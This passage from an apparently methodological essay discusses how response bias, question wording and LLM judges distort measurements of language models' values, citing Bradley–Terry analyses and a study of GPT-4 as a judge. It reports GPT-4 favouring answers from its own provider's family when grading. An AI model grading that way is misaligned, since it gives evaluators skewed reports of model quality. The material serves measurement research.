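A researcher who has only published raw scores can still work out how large a difference in response bias would be needed to produce a gap. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items and the models' true positions are equal, an observed gap D requires their biases to differ by

|Δb| = |D| / |1 − 2p|

Suppose A scores half a point higher than B on tradition. On the PVQ, which has no reverse-keyed items (p = 0), a half-point difference in response bias is enough to produce this gap. If a quarter of the items were reverse-keyed, the difference would have to be one point. With 45% reverse-keyed items, it would have to be five points, the full length of a scale from 1 to 6, so one model would have to answer 6 to everything and the other 1. With balanced keying, no difference in response bias could produce the gap.

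Using this result requires a realistic figure for how much models' biases differ. Meyer and colleagues report average index values of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones, but the index's unit is ambiguous, so these averages can be converted to the PVQ's scale in two ways. The index may be a fraction of the largest possible bias, which is 2.5 points on a scale from 1 to 6. This reading fits their highest reported value, 0.99, and their use of some instruments with only two options. The index could also be in points on a five-point scale.

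| | As a fraction of the largest possible bias | As points on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Typical proprietary model | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Two such models leaning in opposite directions | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| Typical open-weight model | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Two such models leaning in opposite directions | 2.40 | 1.20 |

All figures in the table are in points on the PVQ's scale. Under either reading, two proprietary models with typical biases in opposite directions would differ by more than half a point, so bias alone could produce the whole gap between A and B. A gap of 1.5 points would be too large for typical bias to produce between two proprietary models, but under the first reading, bias could still produce it between two open-weight models.

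These bias estimates come from personality and risk instruments, and the biases may be larger or smaller on value portraits. Bias would also create a smaller gap between two models that lean in the same direction. The check can identify gaps that are too small to interpret without better evidence, but it can't establish that they are due to bias. It covers only response bias, so a gap that passes may still come from social desirability or from questions that measure the wrong thing.

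### Wording that favours one value

Realistic questions often favour one of the values they are meant to compare. Tim, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, tried to separate this bias from models' preferences, using a dataset of 43,960 questions that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 (not the World Values Survey study). In one question, a user who says he is helping the police with a cold case asks how to recover deleted files. The question compares "legal justice" with "experience sharing", and its wording favours legal justice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and its answer scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing.

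Tim treated each question as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the kind of model behind many sports and chess rankings. It gives every value a strength and derives the odds of winning from the difference between two strengths. With a term for the wording, it has the form

ln(odds that v beats w) = θ_v − θ_w + βs

Here s is +1 if the question favours v, −1 if it favours w and 0 if it favours neither, while β measures how much the wording affects the answer. Suppose a model has no preference between v and w, but the value favoured by the wording wins 70% of the time. If three quarters of the questions favour v, v will win 60% of the contests and appear stronger. Fitting β, which is about 0.85 in this case, removes that advantage.

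Such a term is still needed when all models get the same questions. If A follows the wording 70% of the time and B ignores it, v wins 60% of A's contests and half of B's, although neither model prefers v. Tim fitted the rankings separately for each model, so β could reflect how easily that model is swayed by the wording. Using the term still means assuming that the researcher knows which value a question favours and that the wording is equally persuasive in every question.

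The method also needs a lot of data. Tim ranked 3,302 values, which left an average of about 27 questions for each. To test the rankings, he fitted strengths to 90% of the questions and predicted the winners in the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. So for some models, a single ranking of values is a poor guide to how they will answer the next question.

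Like centred scores, the strengths describe priorities within a model, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change any prediction. Their differences are also hard to compare between models. Grok-4's strength for "dramatic craft" was 7.10 higher than its strength for "narrative restraint", while GPT-4.1-mini's was 1.73 higher. Grok-4 may have a stronger preference, or it may act on a mild one more consistently, since either would make "dramatic craft" win more often.

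Tim checked this kind of comparison in longer conversations, using an automated auditor called Petri on four models and twenty pairs of values. For some pairs of models but not others, the rankings correctly predicted which model would lean further towards a value. The test was favourable because he had chosen pairs of values on which the rankings predicted large disagreements. He describes the work as an interim note on a topic he explored only lightly. Grading errors could also affect both the rankings and the conversation results, because both relied on graded answers.

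### When another model marks the answers

Letting models answer freely avoids rating scales and answer positions, but someone has to decide which values an answer expresses. If a language model does this, the assumption of shared bias moves from the models that answer to the judge. The judge has to make the same error about A's answers as about B's. (Prepared responses such as those in *Value Portrait* need no judge, but they have the problems described earlier.)

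Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate how far this assumption fails for judgements of quality. They extend the Bradley–Terry model to a judge that compares two models' answers:

ln(odds that A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + g + a_A − a_B

Here θ is the quality of a model's answers, g is the advantage of being shown first, and a is the judge's affinity for a model. Another term covers answer length. The researchers fitted the statistical model to GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, using both choices between two answers and scores for single answers.

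As a judge, GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider's family, with an estimated affinity of 0.411. This means it would choose the answer from its own family about 60% of the time if two answers were otherwise equal. It also preferred longer answers and those shown second. The preference for second answers favoured Claude v1, whose answers appeared second far more often than first, over Llama 13B, whose answers appeared first more often. Having GPT-4 compare each pair in both orders would have prevented that imbalance.

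The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, which means that about one pair of models in ten changed places.

The estimate of favouritism deserves some caution. Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, and according to a chart caption, correction moved the affiliated models up, when removing favouritism should move them down. If one judge makes all the comparisons, the data can't distinguish a favoured family from a better one even in principle, because θ and a occur only as a sum. The researchers name only GPT-4 as the judge, although they also report variation between judges. A convincing estimate needs judges from several providers, or some answers whose quality the researcher already knows.

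The 0.411 figure can't be applied to values, because MT-Bench measures answer quality. A judge scoring benevolence could favour its own model family more or less than that. For example, it might score a familiar style of reassurance as kindness.

One precaution is to stop judges from marking their own developer's models, as Contreras did. This can create a new error if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose judges 1, 2 and 3 come from different developers, model A from the first and model B from the second. Judges 2 and 3 mark A, and judges 1 and 3 mark B. If judge 1 gives marks one point lower than the others, B's average score falls by half a point for that reason alone. If the same judge had marked both models, its strictness would have lowered both scores equally. Katoch and colleagues' statistical model of scores includes a term for each judge's severity, which can correct this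 error if the judges also mark enough of the same models.

Each comparison takes three model calls, two for the answers and one for the judge. A second judge adds one more call, so extra judges cost less than extra questions. But if all the judges mistake polite answers for benevolent ones, neither adding judges nor correcting for their affinities will reveal the mistake.

| Error | Remedy | What can remain | Main cost |
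|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards high ratings | Balanced keying | Social desirability bias | Writing reverse-keyed items |
| Leaning towards high numbers or the last answer | Reversed labels on half the items | A preference for the words "like me" | Untested, and may need two runs |
| Preferring one option's position | Both orders | A pull towards one half | Twice the queries for two options |
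| The same bias on every value | Centring | Bias on particular values | No comparison of levels |
| Using the scale differently | Anchoring vignettes | Differences in self-description | Extra ratings and two assumptions |
| Wording that favours one value | A question-bias term | Errors in grading | Many questions for each value |
| A judge's favouritism or strictness | Several judges, with terms for both | Errors that all judges share | More judgements |
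| Questions that miss the intended value | None of the above | The whole error | New questions and a behavioural criterion |
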